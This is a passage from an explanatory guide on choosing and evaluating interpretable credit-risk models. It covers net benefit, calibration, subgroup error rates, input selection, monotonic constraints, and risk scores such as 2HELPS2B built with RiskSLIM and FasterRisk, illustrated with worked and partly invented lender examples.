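| Model B | 80% | 1,250,000 | 875,000 | 2,125,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 10% | 0 | 4,500,000 | 4,500,000 |

Model B costs about half as much as Model A despite being 11 percentage points less accurate. A could still be the better model, because its developers may have set its threshold too high. The lender should try a 9.1% threshold on A's predicted risks before discarding A.

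### Net benefit

Net benefit puts the same comparison on a scale that doesn't need sums of money, only the threshold. If n is the number of applicants, TP the number of defaulters refused (true positives), FP the number of good customers refused and t the threshold, then

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

The last term, t/(1 − t), is the weight of a wrong refusal relative to a caught defaulter. At the lender's threshold it is 500/5,000, or 0.1, so the lender accepts up to ten wrong refusals to catch one more defaulter.

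- Model A: 0.02 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.019
- Model B: 0.075 − 0.175 × 0.1 = 0.0575

Approving everyone scores 0 and refusing everyone scores 0.01. The highest possible score is the default rate, 0.1. Model B's score means that using it is worth as much as catching 5.75 defaulters per 100 applicants without refusing any good customers. Multiplying the score by 10,000 applicants and 5,000 per default gives 2.875 million, the amount B saves compared with approving everyone.

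A model with a high AUC may offer little more net benefit than treating everyone. The review's running example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In data on 894 women, it had an AUC of 0.91. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit was 0.44. Performing advanced surgery on everyone had a net benefit of 0.43, because almost half of the women had cancer. Van Calster and colleagues therefore say that no AUC value can show that a model is useful.

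They recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit over a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the outcome. One of them, Vickers, helped introduce net benefit plots in 2006, so it is unsurprising that they favor them. Their advice concerns medicine, but the reasoning about costs applies unchanged to lending, and the lender can use the same measures to compare interpretable models with black boxes.

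### Why the threshold needs calibrated risks

The derivation of the threshold assumes that p is the applicant's real risk. If a model's predictions are half the real risks, an applicant with a real risk of 16% is given a prediction of 8% and gets a loan. The lender is then unknowingly applying a threshold of 18.2% to real risk. Van Calster and colleagues warn that poor calibration around the threshold can make using a model worse than using none.

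ADNEX is a small-scale example of the problem. The women in the study had 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, the formula gives a threshold of 10%, but a threshold of 6% minimised the total harm from errors in these data. The low predictions are a likely reason for the difference.

To check calibration, a lender would usually sort its test applicants into five or ten groups by predicted risk and compare each group's average prediction with the share that defaulted on a plot. The short tree has only three groups to check. If the 2,000 test applicants resemble the training data, about 1,600 will fall in the 6% group, 240 in the 20% group and 160 in the 35% group, with about 96, 48 and 56 defaults respectively. If the middle group had 75 defaults, for example, the lender would have reason to investigate.

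Poor calibration is often simple to fix. Van Calster and colleagues fitted a second, very small model that converted ADNEX's predictions into better-calibrated ones. It kept the patients in the same order, so the AUC stayed the same. Accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse even though the risk estimates had improved, which makes it an improper measure. The lender could recalibrate the tree by replacing its three percentages and leaving the questions as they are.

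### Training under a limit on false alarms

Google recommends training for "the acceptable probability of false alarms, not accuracy", though it cites no study. Suppose the lender will refuse no more than 10% of good customers. The easiest way to meet that limit is to adjust the threshold without changing how the model is trained. The lender sets aside 1,600 of its training records, of which 1,440 are good customers, and sets the threshold at the predicted risk that only 144 of those good customers exceed. It then checks on the test data that the limit still holds.

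Developers can also build the limit into training. The algorithm then minimises its usual error plus a penalty that grows as the false-alarm rate rises above 10%. The rate jumps whenever one applicant crosses the threshold, so in practice the penalty uses a smooth approximation of it. Building in the limit probably matters most for small models. A tree with two questions can't describe every applicant well, and the penalty favours questions that catch many defaulters while keeping false alarms within the limit.

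A lender can instead give defaults extra weight in training. With ten times the weight, the model's predicted odds of default come out roughly ten times too high, so the equivalent threshold is 50%. A lender that used both the weights and the 9.1% threshold would count its costs twice.

Any fixed limit can conflict with the costs. Van Calster and colleagues criticise rules such as "we need at least 90% sensitivity" because they can imply very different thresholds depending on how common the disease is and how many false alarms the model produces. The lender's 10% limit also conflicts with the costs, since it would rule out Model B, the cheaper of the two candidates. A limit makes more sense when it reflects a constraint that the cost estimates leave out, such as the number of appeals staff can handle.

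### Results by subgroup

A model can work badly for one group even when its average performance looks good. Google therefore advises developers to report false-positive and false-negative rates for each subgroup, and Van Calster and colleagues suggest separate calibration plots. The lender might compare results for applicants under and over 30.

Such results need careful reading. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model assigns each applicant a risk of either 5% or 20%, and the lender rejects those with a 20% risk.

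| | Applicants at 20% | Applicants at 5% | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 (1,000 people) | 500 | 500 | 80% | 46% |
| Over 30 (1,000 people) | 200 | 800 | 50% | 17% |

The predicted risks are right for both groups, yet a good customer under 30 is more than twice as likely to be refused as an older one. A 2018 paper by Loftus, Russell and colleagues, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, explains why. Except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups with equal default rates, no model can be calibrated for every group and also have equal error rates. This conflict lay behind the argument over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica showed that its error rates differed by race. The company that made it replied that it was calibrated,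 which can be true even when error rates differ.

The lender has to choose a fairness measure, and *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* warns against applying any standard one without considering the population and the consequences of errors. Since the lender's threshold depends on calibrated risks, it should insist on calibration in every group. It should still report each group's error rates, because a large gap may mean that the model lacks an input that would separate young customers who will repay from those who won't.

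A subgroup check reveals less when the groups are small. Van Calster and colleagues cite early guidance that a test needs at least 100 to 200 cases with the outcome. The lender's test data contain 200 defaults but only about 30 self-employed applicants, of whom perhaps three defaulted. With three defaults, recall for that group could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. No subgroup check can detect bias in the label itself, as the health algorithm's well-calibrated cost predictions showed.

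### When people dispute the costs

The figure of 500 for a wrong refusal is easy to dispute. A sales manager might say that a good customer would have taken out more loans later. The figure also leaves out any harm to the applicant, who may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. Van Calster and colleagues use "cost" broadly, for any harm that an error causes, and people will weigh such harms differently.

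The lender can choose a model without first settling the argument. It can calculate net benefit for every cost ratio that someone seriously defends and see whether the choice changes.

| Cost of a missed default relative to a wrong refusal | Threshold | Model A | Model B | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 times | 5% | 0.019 | 0.066 | 0.053 |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 0.019 | 0.058 | 0.010 |
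| 4 times | 20% | 0.018 | 0.031 | −0.125 |
| 3 times | 25% | 0.017 | 0.017 | −0.200 |
| 2 times | 33% | 0.015 | −0.013 | −0.350 |

Model B's decisions are better as long as a missed default costs more than three times as much as a wrong refusal, so the managers can focus their debate on that ratio. If the sales manager thinks a wrong refusal costs 1,000, the ratio is five and B is still better. If she thinks it costs 2,500, the ratio is two, and B would be worse than approving everyone.

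This table keeps each model's refusals fixed. Once the lender has the predicted risks, it should apply each threshold to them, so that the refusals change too, and plot the results as a decision curve. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries favoured thresholds from 5% to 40%, and the model did better than treating everyone or no one across that whole range, so they could agree to use it without agreeing on a threshold. An officer still needs a single threshold, and someone at the lender has to choose it and be accountable for it.

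### Additions to the requirement

The lender can now complete its page. The pass marks are again invented, and tests of whether people understand the model remain separate.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A payment at least 90 days overdue within 24 months of the start of the loan, calculated from payment records |
| Known gaps | Ignores the amount lost; no outcomes for applicants whom the lender refused in the past |
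| Costs and threshold | 5,000 for a missed default, 500 for a wrong refusal; refuse above 9.1%; the head of lending reviews both figures every year |
| Performance goal | Net benefit of at least 0.03 on the test data, which is worth 1.5 million per 10,000 applicants compared with approving everyone |
| Calibration | Total defaults in the test data within 15% of the number predicted; a calibration plot for all applicants and for each large subgroup |
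| Also report | AUC, recall and false-alarm rate, overall and by subgroup, with the number of defaults behind each figure; net benefit at thresholds from 5% to 33% |

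## Choosing the inputs and limiting what the model may learn from them

Even a short calculation doesn't help a loan officer if she doesn't understand its inputs, such as "factor 17". The lender should agree on the inputs with its officers before choosing a type of model. It can also prevent the model from learning relationships that make no sense, such as a lower risk for people who miss more payments.

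### Inputs that child-welfare screeners could and could not use

Some of the most detailed evidence on readable inputs comes from a county in Colorado, where MIT researchers worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors who screen reports of possible child abuse. The screeners spend five to ten minutes deciding whether to investigate each report. A model scores each one from 1 to 20, based on how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. The model is a weighted sum of 461 inputs (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, *Sibyl*, 2021).

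*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the inputs, even though the model was simple in form and people had picked its inputs by hand and described them in English. The paper lists properties that an input may need, based on this project and four others.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
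| Readable | Uses words or codes the reader knows | "Age", not "x12" |
| Human-worded | Phrased as the reader would phrase it | "The child has no siblings", not "the child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | Refers to something real that the reader can reason about | Age, but not the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think it is related to the outcome | A screener could not see why missing birth dates for two parents should lower the risk |
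| Abstract concept | Combines several records into an idea the reader already uses | "Participation" in an online course, from hours of video watched and homework attempted |
| Trackable | Leads back to the original records | An average heart rate shown with the full trace |
| Simulatable | The reader could recalculate it | "Total miles travelled per year", but not "yearly miles travelled", which could be a total or an average |

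Screeners often relied on age groups that matched stages of development, such as infant, toddler and teenager. But the model also used the child's age as a number, and seeing both confused them, because one could appear to raise the score while the other lowered it. Screeners also complained about the number of inputs on the screen, and the researchers cut the default display to ten.

These findings come from interviews and from a trial in which 13 screeners worked through cases with partly synthetic data. Nobody measured whether better inputs led to better decisions. The list also leaves out whether an input causes the outcome and whether anyone can change it, which Zytek and colleagues set aside for separate discussion. The lender must consider whether inputs can be changed, because it has promised to tell each refused applicant one change that would have led to approval. At least some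 of the inputs that decide cases must therefore be ones the applicant can change, such as debt but not age.

Applied to the lender's own (invented) records, the list might lead to these corrections:

| Input as stored | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| DLQ12 = 3 | Officers don't know the code | "3 missed payments in the past year" |
| Other loans: FALSE | Awkward wording | "Has no other loans" |
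| Stability index: 62 | Nobody can trace or recalculate it | Use the income and job records behind it |
| Second phone number missing | No clear link to repayment | Leave it out, or find out why it predicts default |

### Converting inputs for training and back again

Developers often change inputs in ways that can help the training algorithm but make the inputs harder for people to read. They standardise numbers by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. They turn a category such as housing into several true-or-false inputs (one-hot encoding). They also fill in missing values with estimates and merge related inputs into one.

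The lender can train on the converted inputs and convert them back before anyone reads the result. Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pyreal*, describe software that does this. For a model that adds up points, the lender's conversions might look like this:

| Step before training | What the model receives | What the officer sees | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardise income (average 30,000, standard deviation 10,000) | 1.2 | 42,000 | Unchanged |
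| Encode housing | Rents: true (3 points); owns: false (1 point) | Housing: rents | Add them: 4 points |
| Group years in present job | 2 to 5 years | 3 years | Use the group's points |
| Fill in a missing income | 30,000 | "Not given; 30,000 assumed" | Unchanged |
| Merge 12 account figures into "factor 17" | 0.4 | No single readable value | Often impossible to divide |

The approach in the last row is best avoided. If the model is a weighted sum, the lender can multiply out the weights and recover a contribution for each of the 12 figures. But if it is a tree, a test on factor 17 depends on all 12 figures, and nobody can restate it as a test on one of them. Merging is harmless when it produces a figure people already use, such as debts as a share of income.

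Some conversions are also unnecessary. A decision tree only compares values with cut-offs, so standardising income makes no difference to it. Elaborate inputs don't always improve predictions either. The MIT lecture *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML* compares two models of Californian house prices, one trained on automatically generated inputs and the other on the original inputs. Both accounted for about 85% of the variation in prices. This is a teaching example with one dataset, but the lender can easily run the same comparison on its own records.

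Zytek and colleagues tested the value of converting back by asking 94 people to rate the usefulness of charts from 1 to 5. The charts explained predictions of house prices and students' results.

| Participants | Readable inputs | Inputs as the model used them |
|---|---|---|
| Little data experience, no work in property | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| More data experience, no work in property | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Worked in property (house-price charts only) | 2.88 | 2.72 |

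Only the first group clearly preferred the readable version, and people with more data experience rated it lower. Of the 23 people in the first group who said what made the unconverted charts less useful, 21 had trouble with the inputs or their standardised values, and one asked what "-0.58 bedrooms" meant. The ratings measure opinions, not whether people understood the charts correctly. Still, the lender's applicants and many of its officers probably resemble the first group, so the lender has good reason to convert the inputs back to readable form for them and to let developers see the model's own inputs.

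### Cutting the list

Google advises using the fewest inputs that meet the performance goal, but does not explain how to find them. The lender can start on paper by crossing out inputs that duplicate others, have no believable link to repayment, or will not exist yet when a person applies. For example, the number of reminder letters sent during a loan would predict default very well in old records, but it would be blank for every new applicant.

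Training can remove more. The child-welfare model used a method called the lasso, which chooses weights w₁, w₂ and so on to minimise

prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, so an input keeps a nonzero weight only if it reduces the error by enough. As developers raise λ, more weights become exactly zero and those inputs drop out of the model. The lasso doesn't guarantee a short list, though. Many of the 461 child-welfare inputs had weights at or near zero, but the first version of the screeners' display still included them all.

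For true-or-false inputs, MIT's lecture describes an algorithm called Mind the Gap, which joins inputs with "and" or "or" and keeps the combinations that best separate the cases. One combination for the lender might be "rents and has been in the job for less than a year".

A plainer method works with any model. The lender removes each input in turn, retrains, and permanently drops the one whose removal does least harm. It then repeats the process with the inputs that remain. To measure the harm, it can divide its 8,000 training records into five parts, train on four and check on the fifth, and rotate until each part has served as the check. The 2,000 test records stay untouched until the list is final. The (invented) results might be:

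| Inputs kept | Net benefit | Loss per 10,000 applicants, compared with 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.044 | – |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.043 | 50,000 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 150,000 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 400,000 |

With only 800 defaults in the training records, a difference of 0.001 could easily be due to chance, so six inputs look about as good as 20. Whether to go down to four depends on how much officers struggle with six. The lender should also compare calibration and error rates for subgroups, since an input can matter a great deal for a small group. Dropping "years of self-employed accounts" would barely change average performance, but it might make predictions much worse for self-employed applicants.

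### When a dropped input comes back

Removing an input does not remove its information if other inputs carry it. Suppose the lender deletes the branch code because of the old factory closure, but keeps the applicant's postcode. Most people use their nearest branch, so the model can associate the old defaults with the surrounding postcodes and make nearly the same predictions as before. The fault is now harder to spot, because a postcode looks like a fact about the applicant. The same can happen when a lender leaves out ethnicity or another characteristic that it is not allowed to use.

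After deleting the branch code, the lender can check whether the remaining inputs still reveal it by training a second model to predict it from them. If that model can identify the branch from postcode and income for 90% of applicants, the deletion has achieved little. The lender could then replace the postcode with a larger region and repeat the check.

In a well-documented medical case, the troublesome information was never an input. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a health care network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, then tested it on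 new images.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone, probably because it could tell them apart. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

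A network can recognise the hospital, but this doesn't prove that the pneumonia network did so, and a further experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each group. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When they set the rates at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large to attribute to chance.

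The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), describes some of the clues to which hospital an image came from. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the picture, and the tokens differed between hospitals. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, since most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify it. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could separate the emergency department's portable X-rays from those of the wards without error. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

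As with the lender's branch code, testing on randomly selected records would not have revealed any of this. The lender should also train the model without the records from one branch or from the latest year, then test it on those records.

### Causes and correlates

Google recommends learning "causal relationships not correlations when possible" and gives the example of using height rather than age to predict whether a child can safely ride a roller coaster.

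Height seems the better choice. A restraint holds a body of a certain size, whatever its age, and age is informative largely because older children tend to be taller. An age limit would admit a small ten-year-old whom the restraint doesn't hold and turn away a tall seven-year-old whom it does. It would also need revising in a country where children are taller on average. But if a rider must stay seated and hold on, maturity matters too, and age is probably a better guide to that than height. A very tall four-year-old might pass the height test and still try to climb out. The example therefore supports including height more strongly than it supports ignoring age.

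A training algorithm would not have settled the choice between height and age, because safety would rise with both in records of past rides. The case for height depends on knowing how restraints work, and little is known in that way about most of the lender's inputs. Long service in a job may make people more likely to repay because their income is steadier, or it may just be more common among careful people. The lender can use it either way, but should write down why it expects the relationship to last and what might end it, such as a wave of redundancies.

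The distinction between correlation and causation matters most when somebody acts on the model. Google points out that people who buy basketball shoes are taller on average, but buying the shoes doesn't make anyone taller. The child-welfare screeners asked what changes to a child's situation could reduce the risk, and Zytek and colleagues note that their model couldn't be used to answer this because it had learned only correlations. The lender can truthfully tell an applicant that two more years in her job would have changed its decision, but not that staying would make her better able to repay.

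### Ruling out relationships that make no sense

Suppose the lender considers another input, the number of household bill payments an applicant missed in the past year. The table uses invented data for all 10,000 records to keep the arithmetic simple. In practice the lender would look only at its training records.

| Missed household payments | Applicants | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
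| 0 | 7,660 | 620 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 317 | 15.9% |
| 2 to 4 | 300 | 60 | 20.0% |
| 5 or more | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |

A flexible model could learn the drop in the last row. With the threshold at 9.1%, the lender would then refuse someone with four missed payments and approve the same person if she missed a fifth.

A monotonic constraint prevents this. It is a rule that the output may move in only one direction as an input rises, with the other inputs fixed. If f is the predicted risk, x the number of missed payments and z everything else about the applicant, the rule is

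f(x₁, z) ≤ f(x₂, z) whenever x₁ < x₂.

In Google's example, an app should be more likely to recommend a coffee shop if it is closer to the user and otherwise the same. The last condition is essential because people may often walk past the nearest shop if it is expensive, but the rule can still hold between two shops with equal prices.

For a single input, the lender can apply the rule by pooling neighbouring groups whose default rates are in the wrong order. The last two groups together have 63 defaults among 340 applicants, or 18.5%. The rates are now 8.1%, 15.9% and 18.5%, so they never fall.

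Models with many inputs, such as boosted trees, need the rule built into training. A boosted model adds up many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The end point an applicant reaches in each tree raises or lowers their score. When the algorithm tries splitting applicants by missed payments, it rejects any split that would give the group with more missed payments the lower value. Later splits on income could still reverse the order further down the tree, so software such as XGBoost also sets a limit. If the two groups have values of −0.4 and 0.2, the midpoint is −0.1, and no later split may take the first group above −0.1 or the second below it. Each tree then satisfies the rule, and so does their sum. The midpoint limit is stricter than necessary, so it can also exclude some models that satisfy the rule.

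Lattice models work differently. A lattice is a table of values at the corners of a grid, and the model finds the risk for any applicant by interpolating between the corners. With two inputs it might be:

| | No debts | Debts at 60% of income |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 4% | 12% |
| Four missed payments | 10% | 30% |

An applicant with two missed payments and debts at 30% of income is in the middle of the grid, so her risk is the average of the four corners, 14%. To make risk rise with missed payments everywhere, the algorithm only has to keep each value in the bottom row at least as high as the one above it. If a training step lowered the 10% to 3%, the algorithm could set both that corner and the 4% corner above it to 3.5%. Interpolation keeps the order at every point in between. Google's *Responsible Development of AI* presents TensorFlow Lattice, the company's free software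 for such models, as a way to build in prior knowledge of this kind. A grid with two values for each of 20 inputs has over a million corners, so developers usually combine several small lattices instead.

### When a constraint is wrong

Some relationships between an input and the outcome change direction. People who have never borrowed may be riskier than those who have repaid two loans, while people with ten loans may be riskier than either. A rule that risk must fall as the number of past loans rises would then be wrong, even if it seemed sensible.

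The lender can look for three signs that the constraint doesn't fit the data. The first is a reversal too large to be chance. If the true default rate for people with five or more missed payments were 20%, a group of 40 would still have three defaults or fewer about 3% of the time, so a lender that examines dozens of groups should expect a few such results. With 30 defaults among 400 people, the rate would be the same 7.5%, but chance would no longer be a believable explanation. The second sign is that the reversal recurs in other years and branches. The third is poor calibration, where the constrained model keeps predicting 18.5% for a group in which 7.5% default, and a model without the constraint does better on held-out records.

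Even then, the data may be misleading about new applicants, because the lender's records cover only people it approved. Officers may have accepted those 40 applicants because each had a guarantor. Similarly, asthma seemed to protect patients in a well-known set of pneumonia records because hospitals treated asthmatics more intensively. The lender's held-out records would contain the same pattern, so the model without the constraint would score better on them. Yet that model would approve people with five missed payments and no guarantor. Before dropping the constraint, the lender should read the 40 files. If guarantors explain the low rate, it should add "has a guarantor" as an input and keep the rule.

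## Scores, decision trees and additive models

Once the lender has settled on its inputs, it can choose a form for the model. Its data are tabular, with a row for each applicant and a column for each input. Three well-tried kinds of readable model suit such data: a risk score, which adds up a few whole-number points; a decision tree, like the three-row one at the start; and an additive model, which looks up a contribution for each input and adds the contributions together. Any of these can become too large for people to follow.

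### Log-odds

Risk scores and additive models work by addition, and percentages don't add well. If heavy debts added 30 percentage points to the risk of default and missed payments another 30, an applicant who started at 50% would reach 110%. These models therefore add on a different scale. If p is the risk, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a risk of 10% means odds of one to nine. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They can take any value, and a total s converts back into a risk with

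p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

| Log-odds | −3 | −2.2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 4.7% | 10% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 95% |

Adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the change in risk depends on the starting point. The same addition raises one applicant's risk from 10% to 23% and another's from 1% to 2.7%. The lender's threshold of 9.1% corresponds to log-odds of −2.3.

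### A score for seizures

Risk scores are about a century old. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a system that gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to predict whether they would succeed on parole. A modern example is 2HELPS2B, which doctors use for hospital patients whose brain activity they monitor through electrodes on the scalp (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). It estimates the risk of a seizure in the next 24 hours. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, give the whole model:

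| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any EEG pattern that repeats more than twice a second | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges (bursts typical of epilepsy) | 1 |
| Any of three named patterns, such as periodic discharges on one side of the brain | 1 |
| A pattern with fast or sharp activity on top of it | 1 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
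|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

The log-odds are the total minus 3. A doctor can work out the risk in her head, see which findings produced it and check each against the recording.

An algorithm chose these six inputs from 87, using 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals. The doctors had asked for no more than six, and for points that agreed with medical knowledge, so that an earlier seizure could never lower the estimated risk.

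Struck, Tabaeizadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk*, then tested the score on new patients. The conference abstract, *Validation of the 2HELPS2B score for inpatient seizure risk prediction*, reports 2,111 of them. Based on the results, *Assessment of the Validity* recommends monitoring patients for at least one hour for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score of 1 and 24 hours for 2 or more, so that the remaining risk of a seizure falls below 5%. Other hospitals have taken up the idea. Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, present such scoring as a way for their Texas hospital to shorten monitoring safely, and *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* tries the score on routine recordings.

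Struck had also helped develop the score, and the validation used past medical records. The results support the score's predictions, but they can't show whether patients do better when doctors act on them.

### How RiskSLIM chooses the points

The algorithm behind 2HELPS2B is RiskSLIM. Write n for the number of training records and s_i for applicant i's total, including a fixed starting value. Let y_i be +1 if the applicant defaulted and −1 if not. RiskSLIM looks for the points that minimise

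(1/n) × Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i s_i)) + C₀ × (number of inputs with non-zero points),

where all points must be whole numbers in a chosen range, such as −5 to 5.

The first part is the logistic loss. For each applicant, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model predicted a 10% risk of default, the loss is 0.11 if the applicant repaid and 2.30 if she defaulted. Low loss requires accurate risk estimates as well as a good ranking, which is why Ustun and Rudin expect it to produce good calibration.

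C₀ is the penalty for each input in the score. If the lender sets it at 0.002, an input stays only if it lowers the average loss by at least 0.002. Developers can also limit the number of inputs directly and make C₀ tiny. This penalty depends only on the number of inputs, so the remaining points can take their best values, whereas the lasso penalises the size of the weights and so shrinks them all.

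With 20 inputs and 11 possible values for each, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ combinations, too many to try one by one. RiskSLIM rules out whole regions of combinations at once. The logistic loss is bowl-shaped, so a flat surface that touches it at one point never rises above it anywhere else. The algorithm collects many such surfaces and uses the highest at each point as a lower limit on the loss that is quick to compute. If the lower limit throughout a region is higher than the loss of the best score found so far, the algorithm can discard that region without checking each combination in it. When no regions remain, it has proved that its score is the best possible on the training data.

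In Ustun and Rudin's tests, which allowed 20 minutes and at most five inputs, RiskSLIM proved its score optimal on two of six datasets. On the other four, its lower bound on the loss was still 3.5% to 27.8% below the loss of the best score it had found.

Proving that a score is the best possible under a given restriction is useful when people disagree about the restriction. If the best possible score with four inputs predicts badly, better training won't help and the lender has to relax the limit. When the seizure doctors later asked for a shorter version of their score, they could compare the best five-input score (AUC 0.816) with the best four-input score (AUC 0.801). They chose four inputs because the fifth would have made the recording slower to check.

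### Why rounding does worse

The traditional method is to fit ordinary weights and round them. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, give an example in which the lasso produces the weights

1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23, 0.15.

Rounding changes the weights to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. This removes half the inputs and reduces the largest weight by almost a third, without adjusting the other weights to compensate. The lasso had already shrunk all six weights before the rounding.

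A developer could instead multiply the weights by 3.45, so that the largest becomes 5, and then round them to 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. This keeps the proportions roughly right, but it makes the totals 3.45 times too large. If the developer still reads them as log-odds, someone whose total was 2, meaning a risk of 88%, now has a total of about 6.9 and appears to have a risk of 99.9%.

Ustun and Rudin compared the methods on census records of 32,561 people, using at most five inputs to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Calibration error here is the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

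| Method | Inputs in the final score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round to the nearest whole number | 2 | 10.5% | 0.787 |
| Scale the largest weight to 5, then round | 3 | 19.5% | 0.813 |
| Give every input +1 or −1 | 5 | 25.4% | 0.814 |
| RiskSLIM | 5 | 2.6% | 0.854 |

Rounding can also leave a score unable to distinguish between customers, and checking calibration alone would not reveal this. On records of a bank's marketing calls, rounding removed every input and gave all customers the same 11.9% chance of opening an account. The calibration error on the training data was only 0.6%, because 11.3% of the customers did open one.

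These comparisons are somewhat unfair to traditional practice because, as Ustun and Rudin acknowledge, their versions of it leave out the human judgement that goes into most real scores. They also tried a more careful rounding method that starts from 1,100 sets of weights and then adjusts the points to lower the loss. On the census data it matched RiskSLIM's AUC, with a calibration error of 3.1%. So the drop in performance comes mostly from rounding one set of weights without checking the loss.

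### FasterRisk and a score for the lender

FasterRisk gives up the proof of optimality in return for speed, and offers several scores to choose from. It first fits weights that need not be whole numbers. It finds the ten best models with one input, tries adding each remaining input to each of them, keeps the ten best results and repeats this until it reaches the permitted number of inputs. This "beam search" can miss the best combination if two inputs are useful only together.

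Next, it collects other models that use different inputs and have nearly as low a loss. Finally, it multiplies each model's weights by a range of numbers and rounds them one at a time, choosing up or down according to the effect on the loss. If m is the multiplier, the risk is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total/m)),

so larger points no longer exaggerate the risk. Liu and colleagues report that all this takes minutes. For breast lesions, they show two five-row scores with AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on test data. One uses the lesion's oval shape and the other uses a second age limit instead. A doctor can pick the one that makes more sense to her.

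With m = 2 and a starting value of −6, the lender's (invented) score might be:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| One missed payment in the past year | 1 |
| Two or more missed payments | 3 |
| Debts above 40% of income | 2 |
| Less than two years in present job | 1 |
| No savings | 1 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 5% | 8% | 12% | 18% | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% |

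An applicant with one missed payment, debts at 45% of income, six years in her job and some savings gets three points and a risk of 18%, so the lender refuses her. It refuses everyone with two points or more, and an officer can put that rule into words: the lender refuses anyone with two missed payments or heavy debts, and anyone with two of the three lesser problems (one missed payment, a new job, no savings).

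This simplicity makes the score coarse. Debts at 41% of income add two points, while debts at 39% add none. The lender could add more cut-offs, but a score with eight rows for debts and ten for income would be as hard to follow as any other long list. Ustun and Rudin therefore let developers cap the number of cut-offs per input. Scores are also much less appealing if the inputs aren't yes-or-no facts. One of Ustun and Rudin's examples, a spam filter, multiplies word frequencies by points, which few people would do in their heads.

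A score also gives each fact the same weight for everyone. If a missed payment is much more worrying when debts are heavy, the lender needs an extra row for people with both problems. If there are many such combinations, a tree may be clearer.

### Growing a tree one question at a time

Most software builds trees greedily. It tries every possible first question, keeps the one that best separates defaulters from good customers, then does the same within each resulting group. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the group's default rate. It is zero when everyone in the group has the same outcome.

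The lender's 8,000 training records have a default rate of 10%, so their impurity is 0.180. Splitting them by the question about missed payments gives a group of 6,400 with a 6% default rate and a group of 1,600 with a 26% rate. The average impurity of the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.167. If no other question gives a lower average, this one goes at the top of the tree.

The greedy method never reconsiders a choice, and it can't see the value of a question that becomes useful only after another. Suppose the lender collects some loans weekly and others monthly, and borrowers default more often when the instalments don't match their paydays:

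| | Weekly instalments | Monthly instalments |
|---|---|---|
| Paid weekly | 5% | 15% |
| Paid monthly | 15% | 5% |

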